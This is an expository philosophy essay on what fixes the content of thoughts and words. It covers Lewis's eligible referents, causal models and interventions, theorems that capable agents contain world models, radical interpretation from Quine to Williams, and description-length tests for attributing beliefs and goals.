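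Putnam used the argument against realists who think that even an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might be false. If words refer to whatever makes the theory true, and nearly any world contains suitable referents, hardly any theory can be false. Lewis noted that a theory could still be false if it were inconsistent or if the world contained too few things. He found the conclusion incredible and inferred that something other than the truth of our theories must limit what our words refer to. He discussed words because Putnam did, but he thought the same problem would arise if we started with beliefs and desires.

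Causation is the obvious candidate for this limit, since Felix causes our uses of "Felix" and the cherry does not. Putnam replied that this just adds more theory, because we can reinterpret "causes" in the sentence "Felix causes our uses of 'Felix'" along with everything else. If "causes" stands for causes*, a relation the cherry bears to our uses of "Felix" exactly when Felix causes them, the sentence is true with the cherry as the referent.

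Lewis answered, as Michael Devitt had, that this misunderstands the proposal. The causal theorist requires that the thing assigned to "Felix" really cause our uses of the name, not that the interpretation make the sentence about causes true. The cherry does not cause those uses, however we reinterpret the word "cause". Lewis pointed out that the causal theorist may still be right, even though Putnam's side can always ask what makes the words of her latest answer refer.

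Lewis concluded that our decisions do not settle what we refer to, or even how it gets settled. He thought Putnam's reply also seems convincing for a deeper reason, which is that we are tempted to suppose words refer as they do only because we have decided that they should. If that were so, any rule of reference would itself be something we say or think, and therefore more theory.

### Eligible referents

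Lewis preferred causal descriptivism to a causal theory. Since causal descriptions really are just more theory, he needed a different limit on reference. Developing a proposal by G. H. Merrill, he suggested that some things are "more eligible" to be referents than others, whatever anyone thinks about them.

Eligibility comes in degrees. According to Lewis, the class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, is less eligible still, and a miscellaneous class is the least eligible. Fundamental physical properties, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible. Other properties are more eligible the shorter the chain of definitions needed to define them in terms of these. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance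 between making our theory true and giving our words eligible referents. This is why people could have a word for cats long before they had one for any property of quarks.

Eligibility counts against interpreting "cat" as referring to cherries, even though cherries are about as natural a class as cats. If we exchanged all cats for cherries, we would have to reinterpret every other word too. "Purrs" would apply to certain silent cherries, and "is heavier than" would stand for a relation that depends partly on weight and partly on how we had paired cats with cherries. The new interpretation would therefore be much less eligible overall.

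Lewis admitted in a footnote that temporal slices of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Eligibility therefore does little to help the causal theorist with finer distinctions, such as whether a thought is about cows or cow stages.

Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that a philosopher who believes them should accept the distinction. Newman would probably have sided with Putnam, because he thought it absurd to treat importance as an unanalysable quality of things. Lewis does analyse what makes the class of cats eligible as a referent, but he takes the special status of the fundamental properties as given.

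Van der Gaast raises a different objection, that Lewis is committed to errors about the external world that nobody could correct. A theory might pass every test and still be false because its terms refer to something more eligible that doesn't quite fit it. But realists already accept this possibility, so the objection will mostly persuade people who share some of Putnam's doubts. Van der Gaast proposes to anchor content in experience instead. Russell's theory was anchored in experience too, so defenders of this proposal have to explain how experience can do more than fix the observational terms.

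### Observing and intervening

Causal connection and eligibility restrict reference from outside a theory. Another approach is to enrich the theory's own structure with causal claims. These claims imply what would happen if someone intervened, so they can distinguish between hypotheses that fit all the same observations.

A causal model consists of variables, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and equations or probabilities that relate each variable to its direct causes. Suppose a hidden cause C is on half the time. Two sensors, S₁ and S₂, each match it with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The graph is S₁ ← C → S₂. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the equations are:

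- C = 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0
- S₁ = C with probability 0.9, and otherwise 1 − C
- S₂ = C with probability 0.9, and otherwise 1 − C

If you see that sensor 1 is on, the hidden cause is on with probability 0.9. Sensor 2 is then on if it matches a cause that is on or mismatches one that is off:

P(S₂ = 1 | S₁ = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now suppose you switch sensor 1 on by hand. This is an intervention, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, write as do(S₁ = 1). To calculate its effect, delete the equation for S₁, set S₁ to 1 and leave the other equations as they are. Sensor 1 no longer carries any information about the hidden cause, which is still on half the time:

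P(S₂ = 1 | do(S₁ = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

We can also build models without a hidden cause, in which one sensor directly affects the other. With suitable probabilities, all three models in the table imply that each sensor is on half the time and that the two sensors agree 82% of the time. Someone who only watched the sensors could not tell which model was right.

| Model | Chance S₂ is on after seeing S₁ on | Chance S₂ is on after switching S₁ on | Chance S₁ is on after switching S₂ on |
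|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ ← C → S₂ | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S₁ → S₂ | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| S₂ → S₁ | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

A system whose expectations match the top row reasons as if the sensors had a common cause. Its expectations depend on both the reading and how the reading came about.

### Why adaptable agents need causal models

An agent with enough good rules of thumb might not need a causal model. Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, studied when an agent does need one.

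The sensors illustrate how the proof works. Suppose an agent sees that sensor 1 is on and can bet that sensor 2 is on too. It gets 1 if it wins, nothing if it loses and 0.7 if it declines to bet. Normally it should bet, because betting gets it 0.82 on average. If it knows that somebody has switched sensor 1 on by hand, it should decline, because betting then gets it only 0.5 on average. An agent that assumed S₁ → S₂ would still expect 0.82 and bet. Its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible average, would be 0.2.

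Now suppose somebody switches sensor 1 on with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent knows q but not whether the switch has happened this time. Its best policy is to bet if q is below 3/13 (about 0.23) and decline if q is above that. An agent that assumed S₁ → S₂ would bet at every value of q. So an observer who knew the payoffs and how often the sensors normally agree could infer, from the value of q at which an optimal agent stops betting, that switching sensor 1 on leaves the probability that sensor 2 is on at 0.5. Richens and Everitt's algorithm also looks for mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

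Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that its payoff depends on. This is true when it classifies pictures, but not when it steers a robot.
- The best policy depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent does well under a large set of changes, which includes interventions on every variable in the environment and random mixtures of them.
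- The agent knows which change has occurred. Adapting to unknown changes is harder, so it would require at least as much knowledge.

For almost all decision tasks that meet these conditions, the policies of an optimal agent determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its policies determine an approximate model. The model's error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

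The theorem is strong because it does not depend on how the agent works or how it learnt. But few real agents can cope with interventions on everything, and an agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may need much less causal knowledge. The theorem also does not cover agents whose actions affect their environment, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

A later theorem does cover such agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that moves through a finite number of states by choosing actions. The agent sees the whole state, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. It must be able to pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in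 a given state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. The method is to offer the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, it might have to choose between making a button work at most 40 times in 100 presses and making it work more than 40 times. Its choice indicates which it is more likely to achieve, and one can estimate how reliable the button is by varying the number 40.

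In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate results of its actions need not have learnt anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

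In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model in the sense that the model can be recovered from its policy. The theorems don't show that the agent consults a model when it plans. Richens and colleagues say so, and add that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The recovered model is also less fully causal than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the probability of each next state but need not specify whether one part of a state affects another part at the same time. An agent could therefore achieve many goals without knowing whether sensor 1 affects sensor 2, as long as nobody tampered with the sensors.

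### What the variables stand for

In both theorems, the researchers supply the labels. Richens and Everitt need to know which variable each intervention changes, and Richens and colleagues state the agent's goals in terms of the environment's states. If someone consistently renamed the states in the environment and the goals, the same behaviour would yield the same numbers under the new names.

The model of the two sensors could equally well describe two smoke detectors and a fire, or two newspapers and the result of a football match. Even if it describes smoke detectors, the hidden cause could be either the fire or the smoke, if they always occur together. We could also swap the labels "on" and "off" for the hidden cause. Each sensor would then match it with probability 0.1, but every prediction about the sensors would stay the same.

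More interventions would help, such as blowing smoke into the building without lighting a fire to see whether the detectors respond. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and an agent whose only task is to predict one detector from the other may never need to distinguish smoke from fire. If its model is about this building and not about a football match, that is presumably because the model gets its input from these detectors, which is a fact about its causal connections and not its structure.

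Something must also make the arrows stand for causation and not for causation*, and a causal descriptivist has to explain the same thing about the word "cause". It would be circular to say that arrows stand for whatever relation lets the system predict what will happen if it intervenes, because to intervene is to cause a change.

Lewis distinguishes meeting a condition from describing it. A system that flips switches and corrects its model when its predictions fail meets the condition of intervening, whatever its symbols refer to. Its predictions succeed only if the arrows in its model match the actual causal relations, which is a good reason to interpret the arrows as standing for causation. A system that had only read descriptions of interventions would lack this direct tie, though it might inherit one from the people who wrote them. Intervening may not be enough for having a concept of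 causation, however. A rat can learn which lever brings food and press it when hungry, but few people would conclude that the rat can think about causation as such.

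## Content as what the best interpretation assigns

When a hungry rat presses a lever, people explain this by saying that it wants food and expects the lever to provide some. Interpretationists base their accounts of content on explanations of this kind, but they disagree about which facts an interpretation should start from and what makes one interpretation better than another.

### Starting from behaviour

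In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people assent.

Quine argued that such tests cannot show what the word refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached parts of a rabbit. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she would first have to translate the local expression for "is the same as". A rival who thinks "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" can translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", and both translators will then expect the same answers. Quine concluded that there is no fact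 about which of them is right.

Davidson's radical interpreter, whom he introduced in 1973, tries to work out the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true. Davidson assumed that she can tell which sentences a speaker holds true before she knows what they mean. Suppose Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on many occasions when it is raining near him. She concludes that the sentence is true when spoken if and only if it is raining near the speaker. This works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather, so she has to be charitable and assume that he is. Davidson thought such charity was unavoidable. If an interpretation implies that Kurt thinks rabbits have feathers and live in the sea, there is little reason to say that his beliefs are about rabbits.

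One of Davidson's examples involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for ketches. Davidson thought you should conclude that he uses "yawl" for ketches if he has good eyesight and a clear view. Burge, by contrast, thought his arthritis patient meant the same thing by the word as his doctor and had a false belief. A companion who lets other sailors correct him is probably more like the patient, so an interpreter needs to know how he would respond to correction as well as what he can see.

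Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on what a thing's parts are for. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot calculate the currents in its circuits and may know nothing about its program, but she can expect it to make a good move. Dennett proposed, roughly, that we work out what a system believes by attributing to it the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.

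Dennett argued that these attributions are more than a convenience for people who know too little physics. He imagined observers who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders some shares. Unless they also see him as someone who wants to buy shares, they will miss the fact that he could have placed the order in many other ways with the same effect on the market.

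The strategy works less well when people are muddled. Stephen Stich described a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents and gives 11 cents change from a quarter. He may have forgotten the price, mistaken the coin or subtracted badly, and his other behaviour may not favour any of these explanations. Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about exactly which false belief such a boy has.

### Lewis's problem about Karl

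Quine, Davidson and Dennett all start from behaviour, as Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis instead starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and asks how to derive from them what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and was not proposing a procedure that anyone could carry out. The interpreter just makes that question vivid, so the set-up does not imply that content is relative to an interpreter.

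Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, sets out the two constraints that Lewis placed on Karl's beliefs and desires:

- *Rationalisation.* They should give Karl good reasons for what he does. In the language of decision theory, no alternative open to him should have a higher expected utility.
- *Charity.* They should be what Karl ought to believe and desire. Roughly, some way of learning from experience that would lead us to our beliefs should lead Karl to his, and he should share our basic values.

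Lewis's charity does not require Karl's beliefs to be true. If all his evidence is misleading, he ought to believe something false.

The two constraints can conflict. Suppose Karl has a nut allergy. He watches a cook add nuts to the left of two bowls of soup, and then he eats from the left bowl. Say that soup without nuts is worth 1 to him and soup with nuts −10, and let p be his probability that the nuts are in the left bowl and not the right. The expected utilities are:

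- left bowl: −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p
- right bowl: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Eating from the left bowl is rational only if p is at most 0.5. But someone who has just watched the cook should have a p of about 0.95, which makes the left bowl worth −9.45 and the right bowl 0.45. Rationalisation therefore favours the belief that the nuts are probably on the right, or at least as likely to be there as on the left, while charity favours the belief that they are on the left. An interpreter could also satisfy Rationalisation by giving Karl a strange desire.

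| What Karl believes and wants | Belief suits his evidence | Desire is ordinary | Action makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts on the left; wants to stay well | yes | yes | no |
| Nuts on the right; wants to stay well | no | yes | yes |
| Nuts on the left; wants to be ill | yes | no | yes |

Lewis thought that the correct interpretation is the best compromise, and that if several are equally good, there is no fact about which is correct. Anandi Hattiangadi compares the constraints to voters. If each column of the table counts as one vote, any two of the interpretations tie. She argues that the difficulty is general, because a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a few reasonable conditions. One way out is to measure how badly each interpretation violates each constraint, instead of only ranking interpretations,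 but anyone who does this must justify the weights.

Elliott replies that evidence and behaviour should not vote separately, because what matters is how Karl's behaviour would vary with his evidence. If he would push the bowl away on being reminded of the nuts, he does not want to be ill. If he would have eaten from the left bowl even after seeing the nuts go into the right one, he was probably just reaching for the nearer bowl. Lewis made room for such facts in a later paper. Let P(w) be Karl's probability for the possible world w, and U(w) the value he places on it. After evidence e, the expected value of an act b is:

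V(b | e) = Σ_w P(w | e ∧ b) U(w)

P and U fit Karl's state if, for every e he might receive, he would then perform an act with at least as high a value as any alternative.

In Lewis's considered view, contents belong to inner states and depend on the role those states typically play in people like Karl. Karl may believe that he is a fool even if nothing in his own behaviour suggests it, because he is in a state that leads other people to behave as if they were fools. This answers the charge that the theory is a form of behaviourism. It also means that an interpreter has to study other people before understanding Karl.

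### Truth or knowledge

Timothy Williamson has proposed that the best interpretation maximises what a thinker knows, not how many of his beliefs are true. In his example, a man wrongly thinks he can read character from faces. He looks at a woman and forms many false beliefs about her. By coincidence, they are all true of another woman, whom he has never met. If the best interpretation maximised true beliefs, he would be thinking of the woman he has never met, which is absurd. Maximising knowledge avoids this result, because he has only guessed and so knows nothing about her, but he can know that the woman he sees is standing in front of him.

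On this proposal, causal connections help to fix reference because they are ways of coming to know about things. The example is less effective against Lewis, whose principle of charity concerns evidence, because the man has no evidence about the absent woman either. Williamson's account also does not reduce content to something else, because knowing is itself a state with content. Siantonas (2023) develops a theory in terms of what thinkers are best disposed to know and applies it to cases such as Swampman.

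### Interpretations that fit equally well

Somebody throws a rock at Sally, who has no language, and she jumps aside. She presumably believes the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid it. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives a perverse interpretation that also makes sense of her jump. On this interpretation, Sally believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks jumping aside will magically make it turn round.

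In *Representational Scepticism*, Robert Williams (2016) develops a harder case from a brief argument by Lewis. Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end to send them flying towards him. On the ordinary interpretation, he thinks he lives in a world like ours and wants to be rich in it. On the rival interpretation, he thinks nature behaves normally only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, and he wants to be rich in a world like that.

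The trick is to transfer all of Karl's attitudes from ordinary worlds to bubble worlds. Let π swap each ordinary world with a bubble world that is exactly like it inside the bubble, and leave any other worlds alone. Then give Karl new probabilities and values:

P\*(π(w)) = P(w) and U\*(π(w)) = U(w)

Everything Karl perceives and does lies inside the bubble, so e and b are true in w if and only if they are true in π(w). It follows that:

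Σ_w P\*(π(w) | e ∧ b) U\*(π(w)) = Σ_w P(w | e ∧ b) U(w)

Every act has the same expected value on both interpretations, whatever Karl experiences, so his choices can't be evidence for one over the other. Williams points out that Lewis's original argument depends on a particular theory of rational choice and fails on the one Lewis held, but also looks for ways to generalise the argument.

Karl could believe in the bubble and still be perfectly consistent and choose sensible means to his ends, which philosophers call structural rationality. But nothing in his experience gives him reason to think that nature changes a few hundred miles away. If an interpretation should also make him substantively rational, meaning that he responds well to reasons, the ordinary interpretation is better. Lewis got a similar result from what he called principles of humanity, which count against odd basic desires,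 such as a craving for a saucer of mud, and against odd expectations and ineligible contents.

Chalmers doubts that this sort of rationality helps to determine content. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, he observes that we can easily imagine amoral people, and even people who never learn from experience, but find it much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. Interpretationists can accept that unreasonable people exist. They claim only that the correct interpretation does not make anyone more unreasonable than necessary. That claim excludes the bubble, which makes Karl's beliefs less reasonable without explaining any more of what he does.

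### Williams's combined theory

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2020) explains content in three layers. Perceptions and intentions get their content from biological functions, beliefs and desires from interpretation, and sentences from conventions, much as Lewis held.

To make sense of Sally's jump, an interpreter has to know that she saw a rock coming towards her and tried to move aside. These are already facts about content, so the theory would be circular if they depended on her beliefs. Williams therefore borrows from Neander. A perceptual state represents what it has the function of being caused by, and a state that controls movement represents the movement it has the function of producing.

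In a précis of *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) argues from two examples that a simple account based on functions does not extend to beliefs and desires. Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls down. Harry wants world peace and does not get it. The wall's standing tomorrow did not cause Sally's belief, and Harry's desire does not bring about peace, yet nothing in either of them is malfunctioning. Williams also wanted a more general theory because he doubted whether the rivals of interpretationism could explain highly theoretical beliefs or the meaning of a word like "of", as he told the blog Imperfect Cognitions in *The Nature of Representation* (2015).

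Williams's interpreter assigns Sally's inner states the beliefs and desires that make her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. This rules out the perverse story about the rock, because Sally has a reason to believe that the rock is approaching and a reason to want to avoid pain. The first reason comes from her perceptual state, which has the function of being caused by things that approach her. Williams treats facts about what is a reason for what as a basic ingredient of the theory and does not reduce them to physical facts. Chalmers thinks that a naturalistic account of content would then need a naturalistic account of rationality, which is itself a large task.

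Whether Williams needs both functions and substantive rationality is disputed. Elliott argues that Lewis could do without separate functions, because he solved for experiences, beliefs and desires together. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for an experience of something round, but only if it also leads to the right beliefs and behaviour. Solving for all three together avoids the circle, but it leaves the interpreter with more unknowns, so more interpretations will probably tie for best.

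Chalmers thinks functions could fix nearly all content. If perception already represents things as one metre apart, Sally can use the same notion 200 times over to think about something 200 metres away, so her thoughts are no longer confined to the bubble. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that functions cannot settle which relation her notion stands for. A deviant relation could match "one metre apart" everywhere Sally and her ancestors have been and differ only far away, so her perceptual system may equally well have the function of responding to either relation. A defender of functions could say that only the ordinary relation caused anything, but this already treats some relations as better suited to explanation than others, which is the kind of help Williams wants from substantive rationality.

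Williams uses the same idea to answer interpretations that give each concept a bizarre referent but leave the truth conditions of whole thoughts unchanged, as in Putnam's exchange of cats and cherries. People use general concepts to explain what they observe, and bizarre properties explain things badly, so such an interpretation would attribute worse reasoning to them. Imogen Dickie objected with a case in which a demon hits balls about so that the red ones always seem to turn upwards. Redness explains nothing there, yet Sally, who is watching one of the balls, can surely still think about it. Williams replies that "red balls turn upwards" is still a good explanation of what she has seen, even though it is false. He concedes that this assumes a property can be fit for explanations even in a world where it explains nothing.

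### Lookup tables and remote control

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations without any reasoning. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. With only ten sensible things to say at each of 40 turns, the list would have 10⁴⁰ entries, so nobody could build the machine. But if it existed, it would converse like an intelligent person. A robot that selected its movements from such a list could have all of Sally's dispositions to behave. If those dispositions determined what she believes, the robot would share her beliefs, which most people find very hard to believe.

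In 1983, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human-looking body with no brain of its own. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, making it do whatever a typical human would do in its situation. The body passes every behavioural test, but it is hard to believe that it thinks.

An interpretationist can reply to Peacocke that the body is only part of the system we should interpret. If the computer on Mars takes in what the body's senses detect, reasons about it and chooses a movement, the body and computer together may well have beliefs, and the body's brain is just far away. If the computer only looks up what a human would do, the example raises the same problem as Block's. And if a Martian operator makes the choices, the beliefs and desires that explain them are the operator's. This seems a good reply, but it requires an interpreter to look at where the behaviour comes from, so someone who counts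 only what the body does can't use it.

Block's machine is a more serious problem because the whole mechanism is inside it. One could reply that no such machine is possible in practice, and that anything that really behaved like Sally would have to process information more flexibly. That is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence of belief, but it does not explain what belief is.

Williams's first answer was to assign contents to separate inner states that stand between perception and action. The lookup robot has no such states, so it has no beliefs. Pautz objects that a creature could have beliefs even if its brain were a neural network without a separate state for each belief. Pautz also imagines that Sally has an inner state that has always served as her belief that a lion is near. On one occasion, a pebble causes this state, which makes her reach for the pebble. If an inner state's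 usual role fixes its content, Sally briefly believes that a lion is near, although this belief doesn't fit anything she experiences or would do.

In his reply, Williams drops the requirement that every thinker have a separate state for each belief. Instead, an interpretation should apply to whatever the creature thinks in, whether that is something like sentences or something like maps. The correct interpretation of Sally could not apply to the robot, whose states have a different structure, so the robot need not share her beliefs. This doesn't clearly show that the robot has no beliefs at all, since an interpretation of the whole machine at each moment might still make sense of what it does. To rule that out, Williams probably needs to add that some inner organisations are too simple for belief.

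### Interpretation and the environment

Interpretationism allows an interpreter to use facts outside the thinker. Lewis's interpreter knows all about Karl's surroundings, and Davidson's interpreter matches sentences with the weather. An interpreter who visits Earth and Twin Earth has good reason to take Oscar to be talking about H2O and his twin about XYZ, because those are the liquids they drink and point to.

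On Williams's theory, externalism about belief follows from externalism about perception. He considers an exact duplicate of Sally who, like Swampman, comes into being by chance. The duplicate's states have no functions, so her perceptions have no content and give her no reason to believe anything, even when she seems to see a tomato. Williams admits he resists attributing content to her "only with effort". Pautz suggests that an interpretationist could start instead from how things consciously appear to her. If those appearances depend only on what is inside her, she has the same reasons as Sally to think that something red and round is in front of her, and an interpreter can credit her with that belief.

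Lewis used contents of both kinds. In Elliott's example, Karl sees Bernard sneaking through the shadows but does not recognize him. The content that best captures the role of Karl's belief is that the person in front of him is sneaking about, and a duplicate of Karl who was watching somebody else would share it. But because Karl is looking at Bernard, we can also say that he believes Bernard is sneaking about, which is not true of the duplicate.

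## What makes one attribution of content a better explanation than another

Interpretationists credit a subject with whatever beliefs and desires best explain what it does, so they need a standard for comparing explanations. At least four are plausible. Suppose a dog goes to the front door at six every evening, just before its owner comes home. We could explain this by saying that the dog expects her, or that it likes lying on the doormat at six.

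- *Prediction.* A good attribution makes what we observe probable. A dog that expects its owner will probably wag its tail when a key turns in the lock, but a liking for the doormat gives us no reason to predict this.
- *Simplicity.* A good attribution does not need a separate belief or desire for everything the dog does.
- *Generality.* It covers many kinds of behaviour. If the dog expects its owner, that also explains why it waits at the back door when her car is behind the house.
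- *Support for interventions.* It gives the right answer about what would happen if somebody changed the situation. If the owner came home at four for a month, a dog that expects her should start going to the door at four.

These standards can conflict. A list of everything the dog has ever done fits the record perfectly but is neither simple nor general. "It is a friendly dog" is simple and general but predicts little.

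### Description length

Data compression offers a way to weigh the standards against one another. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used it to explain in what sense beliefs are real. A bit map describes a black-and-white picture by listing the colour of every dot. On Dennett's view, the picture contains a real pattern if a more efficient description exists, even if nobody has found it. An illustration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, reproduced by Geometry Matters, shows six increasingly noisy images. Each takes up 65 KB uncompressed, while the compressed files take up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, so the last image contains no pattern that the compression could use.

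Beliefs and desires are patterns in this sense. An observer who knows what Anna believes and wants can predict much of what she does without keeping track of her neurons.

To compare two hypotheses about the same data, we can add up two lengths:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome that has probability p under the hypothesis. An outcome that is certain takes 0 bits, a fair coin toss takes 1 bit, and an outcome with a probability of 0.05 takes about 4.3 bits. The better hypothesis has the lower sum of L(H) and L(D | H).

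Simple hypotheses have a small L(H), and hypotheses that predict well have a small L(D | H). Generality counts because we state a hypothesis only once, however many kinds of data it covers. But interventions count only if the data include some.

### An invented case

Suppose a system uses a sensor to decide when to cool a room, and one of its internal states rises and falls with the sensor's reading. Is that state about the reading or about the room's temperature, which usually causes the reading?

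In 100 trials, the system has just heated the sensor itself. In 95 of them, it discounts the high reading and does not cool the room. If the state is about the cause of the reading, discounting makes sense, because a sensor that the system has just heated is a poor guide to the room's temperature. We can give discounting a probability of 0.95 on this hypothesis. If the state is about the reading itself, the system has little reason to discount it, because the reading is just as high whatever caused it. We can give discounting a probability of 0.05 on this second hypothesis.

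| Hypothesis | Bits for the 95 trials with discounting | Bits for the other 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is about the cause | 7.0 | 21.6 | 28.6 |
| The state is about the reading | 410.6 | 0.4 | 411.0 |
| None: list the results | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Describing the results takes (95 − 5) × log₂ 19, or about 382, fewer bits with "about the cause" than with "about the reading". "About the cause" is therefore the better explanation if stating it takes fewer than 382 extra bits, which is about 48 characters of ordinary computer text. Describing the results with "about the reading" takes even more bits than a plain list of them.

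It matters that the data include interventions. If the system had never heated the sensor, the two hypotheses would have made the same predictions, and no number of trials could have favoured either.

A defender of "about the reading" can add an exception that the system ignores readings it has just raised by heating the sensor. The amended hypothesis also gives discounting a probability of 0.95, so only the lengths of the two hypotheses now matter, and the one with the exception may well be shorter. But suppose the system also discounts readings after it has cooled the sensor, covered it, moved it or shaken it. If "about the cause" is 60 bits longer than the bare "about the reading" and each exception adds 15 bits, the two are equal after four exceptions, and the fifth makes "about the cause" shorter. "About the cause" also applies to kinds of interference that nobody has tried yet, which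 a list of exceptions does not cover.

These lengths depend on the language in which we state the hypotheses. The interpretation on which Karl thinks nature behaves normally only inside a bubble predicts his choices as well as the ordinary one does, but it is longer in English because we have to describe the bubble. Someone could invent a language in which the bubble takes one short word and ordinary space takes a paragraph. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of the instructions for translating one language into the other. Enough data will outweigh that amount if two hypotheses make different predictions, but not if they make the same predictions, as in Karl's case.

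Comparing interpretations by description length therefore requires something like Lewis's notion of eligible referents. Eligibility is itself a kind of description length, measured in a privileged language whose basic words stand for the fundamental properties. Anyone who rejects privileged languages must accept that some questions about which interpretation is better have no answer.

### Agents and devices

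Before we ask which goal a system has, we can ask whether goals help to explain it at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares device descriptions, which state how a system responds to its inputs, with agent descriptions, which state a goal from which the observer must work out what the system would do.

Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. For AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays the board game Go, a device description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

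To turn these comparisons into a probability, Orseau and colleagues start with even odds that a system is an agent. M_agent is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to its behaviour, and M_device is the same for the device descriptions. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The averages are weighted. In the general version, a description ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This makes the comparison close to a comparison of total description lengths.

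They tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. In the device descriptions, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is in front of the triangle. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode each path, converted from natural logarithms, and lower is better.

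| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Given the straight path to the magenta balloon, the triangle is about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The slow path to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change on the way. With a fixed goal, the agent description would have taken 133 bits, and the device description would have been the better explanation. The random path would take 200 bits to list move by move, and neither kind of description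 improves on that.

These results depend on where the researchers drew the line between the system and its surroundings, which moves they allowed, how they set up the grid and which four goals they considered. Those goals did not include avoiding walls, though one might say that the triangle that turns at walls wants to do this. The researchers accept that the answer depends on an observer's background knowledge.

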